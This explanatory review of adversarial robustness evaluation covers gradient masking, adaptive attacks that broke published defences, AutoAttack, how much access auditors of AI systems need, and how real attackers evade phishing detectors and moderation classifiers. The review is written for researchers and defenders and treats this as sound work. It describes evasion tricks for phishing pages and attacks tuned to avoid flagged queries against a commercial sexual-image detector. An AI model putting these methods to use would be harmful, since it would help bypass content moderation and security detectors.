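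### One number for comparing results

Researchers can specify a white-box test on images briefly. They choose a dataset, limit each pixel change to, say, 8/255, and report robust accuracy. Rando and colleagues say that earlier work of this kind had simpler threat models and clearer measurements than current research on language models. The format works in practice, and researchers use it to rank models on RobustBench.

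Researchers running a black-box test also have to set a query budget and choose among the 24 threat models that Suya and colleagues distinguish. Two success rates may therefore come from quite different tasks even when the dataset and perturbation budget are the same. Mahmood and Rathbun developed a framework for deciding when such results are comparable.

The single white-box number can still be misleading, because a weak attack makes a defence look strong, as the earlier results for projected gradient descent with different numbers of steps show. Researchers can correct this by running a stronger attack on the same model under the same limit. The more accurate result can replace the old one because both measure the same thing.

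Comparisons are harder for language models, where researchers rarely use a perturbation budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) reports that researchers usually set their own query limits in papers on black-box jailbreaks, which make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. Some attacks also use a second language model to write or improve the prompts, and a count of queries to the target leaves out that extra computation. A higher success rate may mean that an attack is more efficient, or only that it had more attempts.

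## Why defences are tested against an attacker with full access

An attacker with full access to a model can also carry out any query-based attack, by running the model on their own computer and looking only at its outputs, without contacting the target. Full access therefore never makes an attacker weaker, which is the main argument for testing defences with white-box attacks.

### The best attack and the best attack tried

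To state the argument exactly, fix the attacker's goal, the perturbation budget and the amount of computation. Let W be the set of all attack algorithms that may use the internals, and let B be the set of those that only send inputs and read outputs. Every algorithm in B also belongs to W. If S(a) is the success rate of attack a, then

max { S(a) : a in B } ≤ max { S(a) : a in W }

because adding members to a set cannot lower its maximum. Accuracy under the best white-box attack is therefore a floor. No black-box attacker working under the same limits can push accuracy below it, whatever the query budget and whether the target returns scores or labels. A defender who knew this floor wouldn't need to test each kind of feedback separately.

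The inequality holds only if the white-box attacker has everything the black-box attacker has. Someone who knows the network's parameters but not the filter in front of it cannot reproduce the system's answers. If the black-box attacker has the training data, the white-box attacker needs it too. The white-box attacker also needs enough compute to run the forward passes that replace the black-box attacker's queries.

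Studying white-box attacks also implies, as Goodfellow points out, that the defender moves first and the attacker responds. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins.

In practice, nobody can compute either maximum. Researchers run a few known attacks from W and a few from B, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that the ones from W are stronger. If the white-box attacks they try are poor, a black-box attack can beat them. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower the measured figure.

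This explains an apparent contradiction between two papers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers. Mahmood and colleagues write that white-box robustness doesn't automatically mean black-box robustness. The first is true of the best possible attacks, and the second of the attacks researchers have actually run.

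### Kerckhoffs's principle

The inequality only ranks the attackers. To argue that a defender should expect the strongest one, researchers borrow a principle from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Security should depend on the key, which users can change.

Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) likewise says that a compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. Neither of these requirements includes knowledge of the model's parameters. Kerckhoffs's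 principle alone therefore justifies assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, but not that they have white-box access.

To serve as a key, a model's parameters would have to meet the two conditions Carlini and colleagues give for a good secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

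By these standards, a network's parameters are a poor secret. Replacing them means retraining the network, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations for the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defence. Attackers can also use queries to train a substitute similar enough that many attacks on it transfer to the original, even if they don't recover the exact parameters. Keeping the parameters private still helps, because an attacker then needs more time and queries.

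Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying defences that don't involve attackers: to find a system's worst-case behaviour and to measure how far models fall short of people. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a search that uses gradients might find one quickly. When the aim is to find the worst case, there is no reason to withhold information from the searcher.

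### A loss with flat steps

When a black-box attack beats the white-box attacks researchers have tried, the usual cause is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove them.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) suggest the simple case of a network that rounds its final scores very finely. The linear classifier from earlier has 3,072 inputs with weights of ±0.01, its "cat" score leads its "fox" score by 0.69, and the budget is 8/255. Suppose the defender now rounds this lead to the nearest 0.0001.

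The rounded lead changes in steps as one pixel changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged. Projected gradient descent starts from a random point, which typically shifts the lead by about 0.01, but the gradient then gives it no direction to follow either.

A black-box attacker can measure the slope over a wider interval. Raising one pixel by 8/255 and then lowering it by the same amount produces two leads that differ by

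2 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.0006

This is about six rounding steps, so the attacker can tell the sign of the weight from the rounded scores. After 6,144 queries, the attacker knows every sign and can shift the lead by 0.96.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Lead of "cat" afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Gradient of the rounded lead | 0.69 | Cat |
| Central differences | 6,144 queries for scores | −0.27 | Fox |
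| Fast gradient sign method, rounding removed | Gradient of the unrounded lead | −0.27 | Fox |

The last row shows why this example doesn't contradict the inequality. The first attack failed because it used the model's internals badly. A white-box attacker can notice the rounding, remove it, and get all 3,072 signs from one backward pass.

Black-box tests can also miss adversarial examples. If the defender rounds the model's scores to the nearest 0.1, most single-pixel changes don't alter the score the attacker sees. Carlini and colleagues report that gradient-free attacks fail most often because the model has random components. A defence therefore has to withstand several kinds of attack before the result is good evidence of robustness.

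### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These were the defences whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker.

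They found three causes of masking and used a different technique against each:

- Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding, or from numerical errors. The attacker substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
- Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the input or network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).
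- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as running an image through a network many times before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the long computation.

The table compares the accuracy reported in some of the original papers with the accuracy under the new attacks. Perturbation budgets and datasets differ between rows.

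| Defence | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as removing and restoring pixels | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to a pixel often leave the row unchanged, so the encoding changes in steps, as it does with rounding.

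Results in the original paper on this defence suggested that its white-box attack was too weak. That attack left the adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples from another model reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker can use those examples too, so the best white-box attack would reduce accuracy to 67% or lower. The new attack reduced it to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without the encoding.

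Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that a gradient-based attack is missing adversarial examples. These include a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one, a single-step attack doing better than one that takes many steps, and random sampling finding adversarial examples where gradients don't. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should also succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the whole image, so the attack is at fault if it doesn't.

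Two of the defences didn't mask gradients. One was Mądry and colleagues' defence, and the new tests didn't lower its claimed accuracy. The other was a variant of adversarial training with much lower accuracy.

### What an adaptive attack requires

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete, using everything they know about it. Only the threat model limits what the attacker can do. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack to the new version.

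Almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues. They then chose 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, all claiming white-box robustness, and got past every one. This shows that an attack described as "adaptive" can still be weak. It doesn't give a failure rate for all published defences, because they picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas.

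Often the original researchers had simply stopped too soon. One defence trained several networks to disagree with one another and reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack, added to those above | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
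| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack that follows the decision boundary | 5% |
| Repeats of the second attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The attacker had the same access throughout. More than half of the original accuracy disappeared before anyone tried a different kind of attack.

Breaking other defences required a new attack objective. One defence looked for adversarial examples by adding random noise to an input and checking how much the model's logits changed. It reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks were easy to catch because they produce unusual inputs. Projected gradient descent makes the model far too confident in the wrong label, while the Carlini-Wagner attack stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the label back.

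Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. The detector classified most of the altered images as normal, catching 17% with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the researchers also averaged the objective over the noise, the detector caught none. Every altered image still fooled the classifier.

They recommend attacking the whole defence, including any preprocessing, and finding out which parts of it matter. The attack's loss should also measure what the attacker needs. One defence used a separate detector for each class, and the original evaluation used an attack that had to fool all the detectors for wrong classes at once, although an attacker only needs to fool the detector for the class that the model predicts. Changing the loss to target one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30%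 to 11%.

This work takes judgement, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that it cannot be fully automated. It also depends on access to the defence. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as testing them, which is why Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and trained models.

### AutoAttack and its black-box check

A fixed set of attacks can still catch many of these mistakes with little effort. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that researchers could test a new defence without choosing any settings. It combines three white-box attacks with Square Attack, the random search that uses only the model's scores.

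Two of the white-box attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust the step size automatically. They start with steps of 2ε and check progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and return to the best point so far. The third, called FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

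One version of projected gradient descent uses cross-entropy, which can give vanishing gradients when logits are very large. The other uses a loss based on the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its basic form is

DLR = −(Z_y − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Here Z_y is the logit of the correct class, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the photograph scored at 62% cat, 31% fox and 7% dog, the cat logit is 0.69 above the fox logit and 2.18 above the dog logit, so the loss is −0.69/2.18, or about −0.32. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves this value unchanged, so a defence can't hide the gradient just by enlarging the logits. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that targets one wrong class at a time.

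Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the exception differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than ten points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those.

The table gives robust accuracy under each attack for four models. They include k-Winners-Take-All and a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues.

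| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, digits | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

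In the first row, the black-box attack is about nine points behind, as expected. In the third row, Square Attack beats the cross-entropy attack by more than 50 points, but both other white-box attacks beat Square Attack. A researcher who had tried only the cross-entropy attack would have reported that this defence was very strong.

For k-Winners-Take-All, the black-box Square Attack fools the model on more images than any of the three white-box attacks. Accuracy under the combined attack is lower still, because AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, and they succeed on partly different images. Croce and Hein also tested nine digit-recognition models, and Square Attack was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine.

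k-Winners-Take-All tested its defence with white-box attacks and transfer attacks, but not with attacks that query the target. Tramèr and colleagues broke an adversarially trained version, reducing its accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. At each of 100 steps they averaged across 20,000 random perturbations of the image, about two million evaluations in total. Their text calls this a black-box attack, but their formula averages the model's own gradients, so it isn't clear which kind of access the result needed.

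The gap between 18.50% and 0.16% also shows the limits of a standard test, although the two teams may not have used exactly the same model. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test. AutoAttack soon became routine, and by 2022 RobustBench had results for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). In 2026 Rando and colleagues still wrote that many defence evaluations lack rigour.

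### How much access auditors need

The same reasoning applies when outside evaluators, or auditors, look for dangerous faults in a company's AI system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs, even if the public will only ever have that much. Their table of techniques, in shortened form, shows what each kind of access makes possible:

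| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Test sets, manual attacks, transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks |
| Grey-box | Attacks guided by the probabilities of possible outputs |
| "De facto" white-box | Gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internal signals, and further training |
| Full white-box | A copy of the parameters |
| "Outside-the-box" | Training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results |

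One argument for giving auditors full access is efficiency. Many black-box attacks estimate gradients that an auditor with full access could compute directly, so an auditor with limited time will usually find more with white-box tools. Advocates of full access concede that some black-box attacks are competitive on language models, but say that white-box methods still find different kinds of failure, such as prompts that look like gibberish to a person.

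The other part concerns questions that no set of queries can settle. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Test queries can reveal this behaviour but cannot rule it out. The auditor would have stronger evidence that the problem is absent if nothing in the model's internal signals distinguished conservative users from liberal ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading those signals are still imperfect.

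Auditors with enough access can also train the model further on a few harmful examples. This sometimes brings back abilities that the developer tried to remove, and it shows what someone could do with leaked parameters.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. "De facto" white-box access addresses this by letting auditors run their own analyses on the company's servers without copying the parameters. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem, because some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. Alternatively, auditors could work at the company's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

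Casper and colleagues report that, as of January 2024, publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary systems were voluntary and gave auditors black-box access, sometimes with limited documentation.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box access. It treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice and the risks are lower than with stronger access. It leaves open when auditors need more. The two papers are compatible because an auditor with white-box access can still query the finished system, and should do so to check whether a fault found inside the model affects users.

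### Defending only against black-box attackers

Some researchers think the emphasis on white-box tests is a mistake. In his talk *Revisiting the adversarial machine learning threat landscape*, Eykholt, then a researcher at IBM, argues that the field should evaluate defences against black-box attacks instead. He thinks many defences designed for the white-box setting only make adversarial examples harder to find, and usually fail against a black-box attacker.

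His observation fits the record of defences that masked their gradients, and it supports adding black-box attacks to every evaluation, as AutoAttack does. It doesn't support dropping white-box tests, because those defences passed only because the white-box attacks were weak, and better white-box attacks broke them.

A better reason to focus on black-box attackers is that a defender may face no other kind. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Brunner (2022) studied attackers who can query a classifier but know nothing about its internals. Many defences gave no extra robustness against his attack, but a few offered a tangible benefit. Carlini and colleagues also accept defending against such attackers as a goal. They say that research on protecting a particular spam detector from people without access to the model needs a very different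 evaluation from research on the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car.

White-box tests can underrate a defence that will face only black-box attackers. In Croce and Hein's results, a CIFAR-10 model by Chan and colleagues kept only 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack but 71.43% under the black-box Square Attack alone, with 5,000 queries per image. If real attackers could do no better than Square Attack, the model would offer considerable protection that the white-box score doesn't reflect.

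It is hard to show that black-box attackers could do no better. One black-box attack is no more conclusive than one white-box attack, and Chan and colleagues' model might still fall to a transfer attack or a label-only attack. Mahmood and colleagues' adaptive black-box attack is a more demanding test. The attacker trains a substitute model on labels from the defended model, as Papernot and colleagues did, so the substitute learns to imitate the defence as well as the classifier. Mahmood and colleagues repeated the test with between 1% and 100% of the training data to see how much protection depends on the amount of data the attacker has.

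Researchers also disagree about whether a defence makes a model more robust if it only increases the computation or queries an attack needs. Athalye and colleagues say that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. That is reasonable for computation on the attacker's own machine, which the defender can't control. But the defender can limit queries, charge for them and watch for suspicious patterns. A defence that raises the number needed from a thousand to a million may therefore stop many attackers, even though all the adversarial examples still exist.

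Keeping a model's parameters private protects it only until they leak or an attacker obtains a good substitute model. A company that relies on this secrecy can still use a white-box test to estimate how much robustness would remain after a leak.

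## What attackers of deployed systems can see and do

Outsiders rarely have a deployed model's parameters. They may also have less access than the usual black-box attacker in a research paper, who can query the model repeatedly and get an immediate answer each time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers and studied three cases from industry: Facebook's defence against spam, a search for adversarial examples among phishing pages, and a contest in evading phishing detectors.

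### Facebook's four layers

Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic image on Facebook with a link for people to click. Many research papers would represent the defence as a single classifier that blocks or allows the image and lets the spammer see the decision. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe four layers instead:

1. Automation: the system looks for bots and scripts, which makes it hard to send many queries in a short time.
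2. Access: posting requires an account, so the system checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. Activity: the system compares the account's behaviour with that of ordinary users, including how fast it acts and how it interacts with other accounts.
4. Application: classifiers inspect the content itself for nudity, hate speech and other banned material.

The classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last layer. A spammer has to get past all four layers and, if blocked, typically cannot tell which one was responsible. The layers also share information. If a detector flags an account as suspicious but can't confirm that it is fake, Facebook may allow it fewer actions. A separate component then selects the response, which may be to remove the post, ban the user, show a CAPTCHA or wait. The same post can therefore get different responses on different occasions.

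Facebook's layered defense would make a label-only attack much harder. If Facebook rejects a post because the account is acting too fast, the attacker learns nothing about the classifier's decision boundary. However, Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how many spammers each layer stops, and they warn that simple tricks can still defeat complex systems.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

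Public records contain few attacks like those in research papers. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They then examined the records of a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate a real website to steal information such as passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers that check features such as logos and login forms. When its score is inconclusive, it passes the page to a human analyst.

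The study covered the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector was uncertain about 9,174 of the hundreds of thousands of inputs it analysed that month. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. They discarded the others because those pages simply differed from the detector's training data, for instance by showing a company's new logo.

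The table shows what they found in the 100 pages, some of which used several tricks.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

None of these tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades. The phishers also had little feedback. To learn whether the detector had flagged their page, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

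Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain how the attackers made these pages, because an educated guess and a gradient-based attack can produce similar results. They say the only way to be sure would be to ask the attackers.

The study's methods could also hide gradient-based attacks. The researchers judged screenshots by eye, and people may not notice a small perturbation. They also examined only pages the detector was uncertain about. Projected gradient descent often makes a classifier very confident in the wrong label, so they might never have seen a page altered this way. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that they rarely use gradients.

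### A contest scored by queries

In 2021, security companies ran a contest in which entrants had to change ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors, while keeping the pages looking the same in a browser. Entrants could not see inside the detectors, but each query returned a probability that the page was phishing. The organisers ranked entrants by how many detectors they evaded across all the pages, then by how few queries they used.

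Four teams evaded every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning attack used 47% fewer queries than the one in third place.

The ranking changes if it takes time into account. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the two winners finished on day 42, the last day of the contest. Together the winners took 84 person-days, seven times as many as the third-placed entrant. But these are calendar days, and the winners deliberately waited to see how others were doing, so the difference in working hours may have been much smaller.

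The winners had originally planned to copy the detectors, which would have taken many queries. When they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred, they relied on their knowledge of HTML instead. The team that came last of the four probably automated most of its work. An attacker with plenty of queries and little time might still prefer that approach.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said that the greater expense in an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common pattern, not computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already get past its defences.

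### What companies let outsiders reach

These cases cover only a few systems, but *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Each described one project and which parts of it outsiders could access.

| What outsiders can do or see | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Send inputs and see outputs | 32.8% |
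| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Send inputs without seeing outputs | 7.4% |
| Everything except the model itself | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |

Another 25.1% left at least one of the relevant questions unanswered, and the rest reported rarer combinations of access. Taking each kind separately, 49.1% let outsiders see outputs, 39.5% let them send inputs, 7.7% made the model public and 6.6% made the training data public.

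To use white-box adversarial examples, an attacker needs both the model and a way to submit inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents allowed this combination, while 34.6% allowed the access needed for a black-box attack. Against the 7.4% who accept inputs but show no outputs, an attacker has few options besides a transfer attack.

Grosse and colleagues also found that research on black-box attacks assumes unrealistic numbers of queries. The table compares the limits respondents reported with the smallest number of queries needed in each of 11 attack papers.

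| Number of queries | Respondents who set this limit | Papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | 0 |

The remaining 19.1% of respondents gave no answer. Most papers use a number of queries in a range that few companies set as a limit, and Grosse and colleagues recommend research on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

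The mismatch is smaller than it looks in the table, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with higher limits or none. About 24% of respondents allow at least 1,000 queries, and about 44% allow at least one, so cutting the queries an attack needs from 1,000 to a handful would less than double the number of systems it could reach. But a company with no query limit can easily add one.

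The survey has several weaknesses. Grosse and colleagues recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and about three quarters of respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Every project counts equally, so a small internal tool has the same weight as a service with millions of users. The survey didn't ask whether systems return confidence scores or only labels, because test participants found such questions too specific. Respondents could report only the access they knew about, so the results leave out undiscovered leaks.

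### Tests on commercial image services

Several early papers reported that attacks on commercial image services almost always succeeded. In 2018, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* demonstrated a single attack on Google Cloud Vision, but later researchers used larger sets of images and reported success rates.

In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They added noise to pictures of cats, rotated them or kept only one colour channel. They report an attack success rate of about 100% for every service except Amazon's, where it was about 50%.

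These changes are much easier to see than a typical adversarial perturbation, and some left the picture upside down. The test also used only 100 cat pictures and counted every answer other than "cat" as a success for the attacker. Microsoft's service mislabelled 42 of the pictures before anyone changed them, so an attacker who did nothing would have had a 42% success rate against it.

A year later, Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, attacked the same four services through a substitute model. The attack needed only two queries per image, and the paper gives its success rate as "over 90%" in one place and "almost 90%" in another. The test again used 100 cat pictures, and Microsoft's service misclassified the same 42 before the attack.

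Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, studied services that detect violence, pornography or politicians in images. Simple image processing got past the detectors in every test for which they report a result. They claim a success rate above 90% for attacks that focus on the main subject of a picture, but their full results for attacks other than simple image processing range from 8% to 100%, and only four of the 27 figures are above 90%.

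These services did have weaknesses, and Li and colleagues say the companies responded positively to their reports. But the headline rates don't show that small, carefully computed changes nearly always work against commercial systems.

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, conclude that query-based attacks work less well against cloud services than research papers suggest. Their earlier paper, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022), describes three common mistakes in tests on local models:

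- Researchers add the perturbation directly to the pixel values that the model reads. Customers of a cloud service send an image file, often a JPEG, and JPEG compression can remove part of the perturbation.
- Some attacks query the model with impossible pixel values, below 0 or above 255. Bandits, for example, does this while estimating the gradient. A cloud service doesn't accept such images.
- Researchers change the image after resizing it for the model. A real attacker usually has to change the original photograph without knowing the size that the model uses.

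Resizing makes the attacker's search harder. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million values, about 20 times as many as the 224 by 224 version a model might receive. Some resizing methods also skip many of the original pixels. Changing a skipped pixel doesn't affect the model's answer, so the attacker measures a slope of zero there.

To test the effect of these mistakes, Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with up to 1,000 queries each. Square Attack and Bandits succeeded less often through a cloud service than on local models. SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of images in either setting. The researchers had built the cloud service themselves from public models, so the results show how much the test procedure matters, but not how often an attack would succeed against Google or Amazon.

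Cloud services also respond more slowly than local models, which can answer more than 100 queries per second. A cloud service typically takes between half a second and two seconds per query, so 1,000 queries sent one at a time take between 8 and 33 minutes. Sending queries in parallel made Wu and colleagues' attacks about five times as fast on average, so response time is a weaker obstacle than a limit on queries.

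### The price of a flagged query

On a site that bans certain images, some queries cost the attacker much more than others. The site simply posts an acceptable picture, but a banned one may lead it to suspend the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query "flagged" if the classifier recognises it as the kind of content the attacker is trying to hide. They calculate the cost of an attack as

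cost = Q · c + F · f

where Q is the total number of queries, c is the basic cost of each one, F is the number of flagged queries and f is the extra cost of each flag.

Attacks designed to minimise the total number of queries (Q) can still make many queries that are flagged (F). Debenedetti and colleagues tested attacks on a ResNet-50 model. ImageNet has no banned content, so they counted a query as flagged when the model gave the correct label. To reach a set L2 distance, HopSkipJumpAttack typically made 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. The Boundary Attack made 4,555, of which 3,843 were flagged.

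About half of HopSkipJumpAttack's queries are flagged because roughly half of the random directions it tests lead back to the correct class. Attacks that use confidence scores usually start from the original image, so nearly every query before the first success is flagged. Square Attack's median of 11 queries on ResNet-50 could mean ten flags on a moderated site before one picture gets through.

Under rules Meta published in 2023, seven violations led to a one-day ban on posting, and ten led to a 30-day ban. Meta also let users upload 1,000 photographs to a single album. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from such limits that one flagged query hurts an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones.

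They designed attacks that make fewer flagged queries but more queries overall, and tested one on a commercial detector of sexual images. The table compares that attack with RayS, the label-only attack they based it on. The last two columns use the formula above with c set to 1.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost if flags are free | Cost if each flag costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
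| RayS | 225 | 172 | 225 | 172,225 |
| Version with fewer flags | 311 | 79 | 311 | 79,311 |

RayS makes fewer queries in total than the other version, but costs more than twice as much if the attacker has to pay for each flagged query. If the attacker gave up each account after seven flagged queries, RayS would use up 25 accounts and the other version 12. Attackers can buy more accounts, so this makes an attack more expensive but not impossible.

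The detector was also harder to fool than the research models. Typical perturbations changed pixels by up to 32/255, enough for people to notice, although the images kept their sexual content. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest the detector was harder to fool because real services accept only whole-number pixel values, while many attacks rely on much smaller steps.

Reducing the number of flagged queries can require far more queries in total. For attacks that minimise L2 distance, the version with the fewest flags cut them by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises earlier work for ignoring unflagged queries, which can number in the millions for every hundred flagged ones. It instead lets the weight of a flagged query, relative to an unflagged one, vary with the system. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*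 (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

A transfer attack avoids this problem unless the attacker trains the substitute on the target's labels, since some of the queries used to collect those labels will be flagged.

Defenders can also look for runs of similar queries. A query-based attack sends many slightly different versions of the same picture, which ordinary users rarely do. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two research systems that look for such patterns, including Blacklight, but leave this monitoring out of their cost estimates. Researchers have defeated such detectors, so a company cannot rely on them alone.

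### When a robust model is worth the cost

If most attackers lack access and have cheaper options, a company may not need a robust model. In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, made this argument with a break-even calculation similar to the one Goodfellow suggested for choosing between models. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes mistakes at the same rate on all inputs. If every mistake costs the same, the models break even when

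(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

which simplifies to z = pA. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even if training it cost nothing extra.

The result depends heavily on the cost of a successful attack. If one costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake and the other figures stay the same, the robust model could lose about 8.7 points of accuracy and still break even. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference in cost can be even larger. For example, a bank may recover money from an ordinary bad loan, but not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad.

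The assumption about the robust model is optimistic, because even the best CIFAR-10 defence makes far more mistakes on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Raff and colleagues are pessimistic about training, however. They say that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, while Bartoldson and colleagues put the increase at about nine times per training step for a common method.

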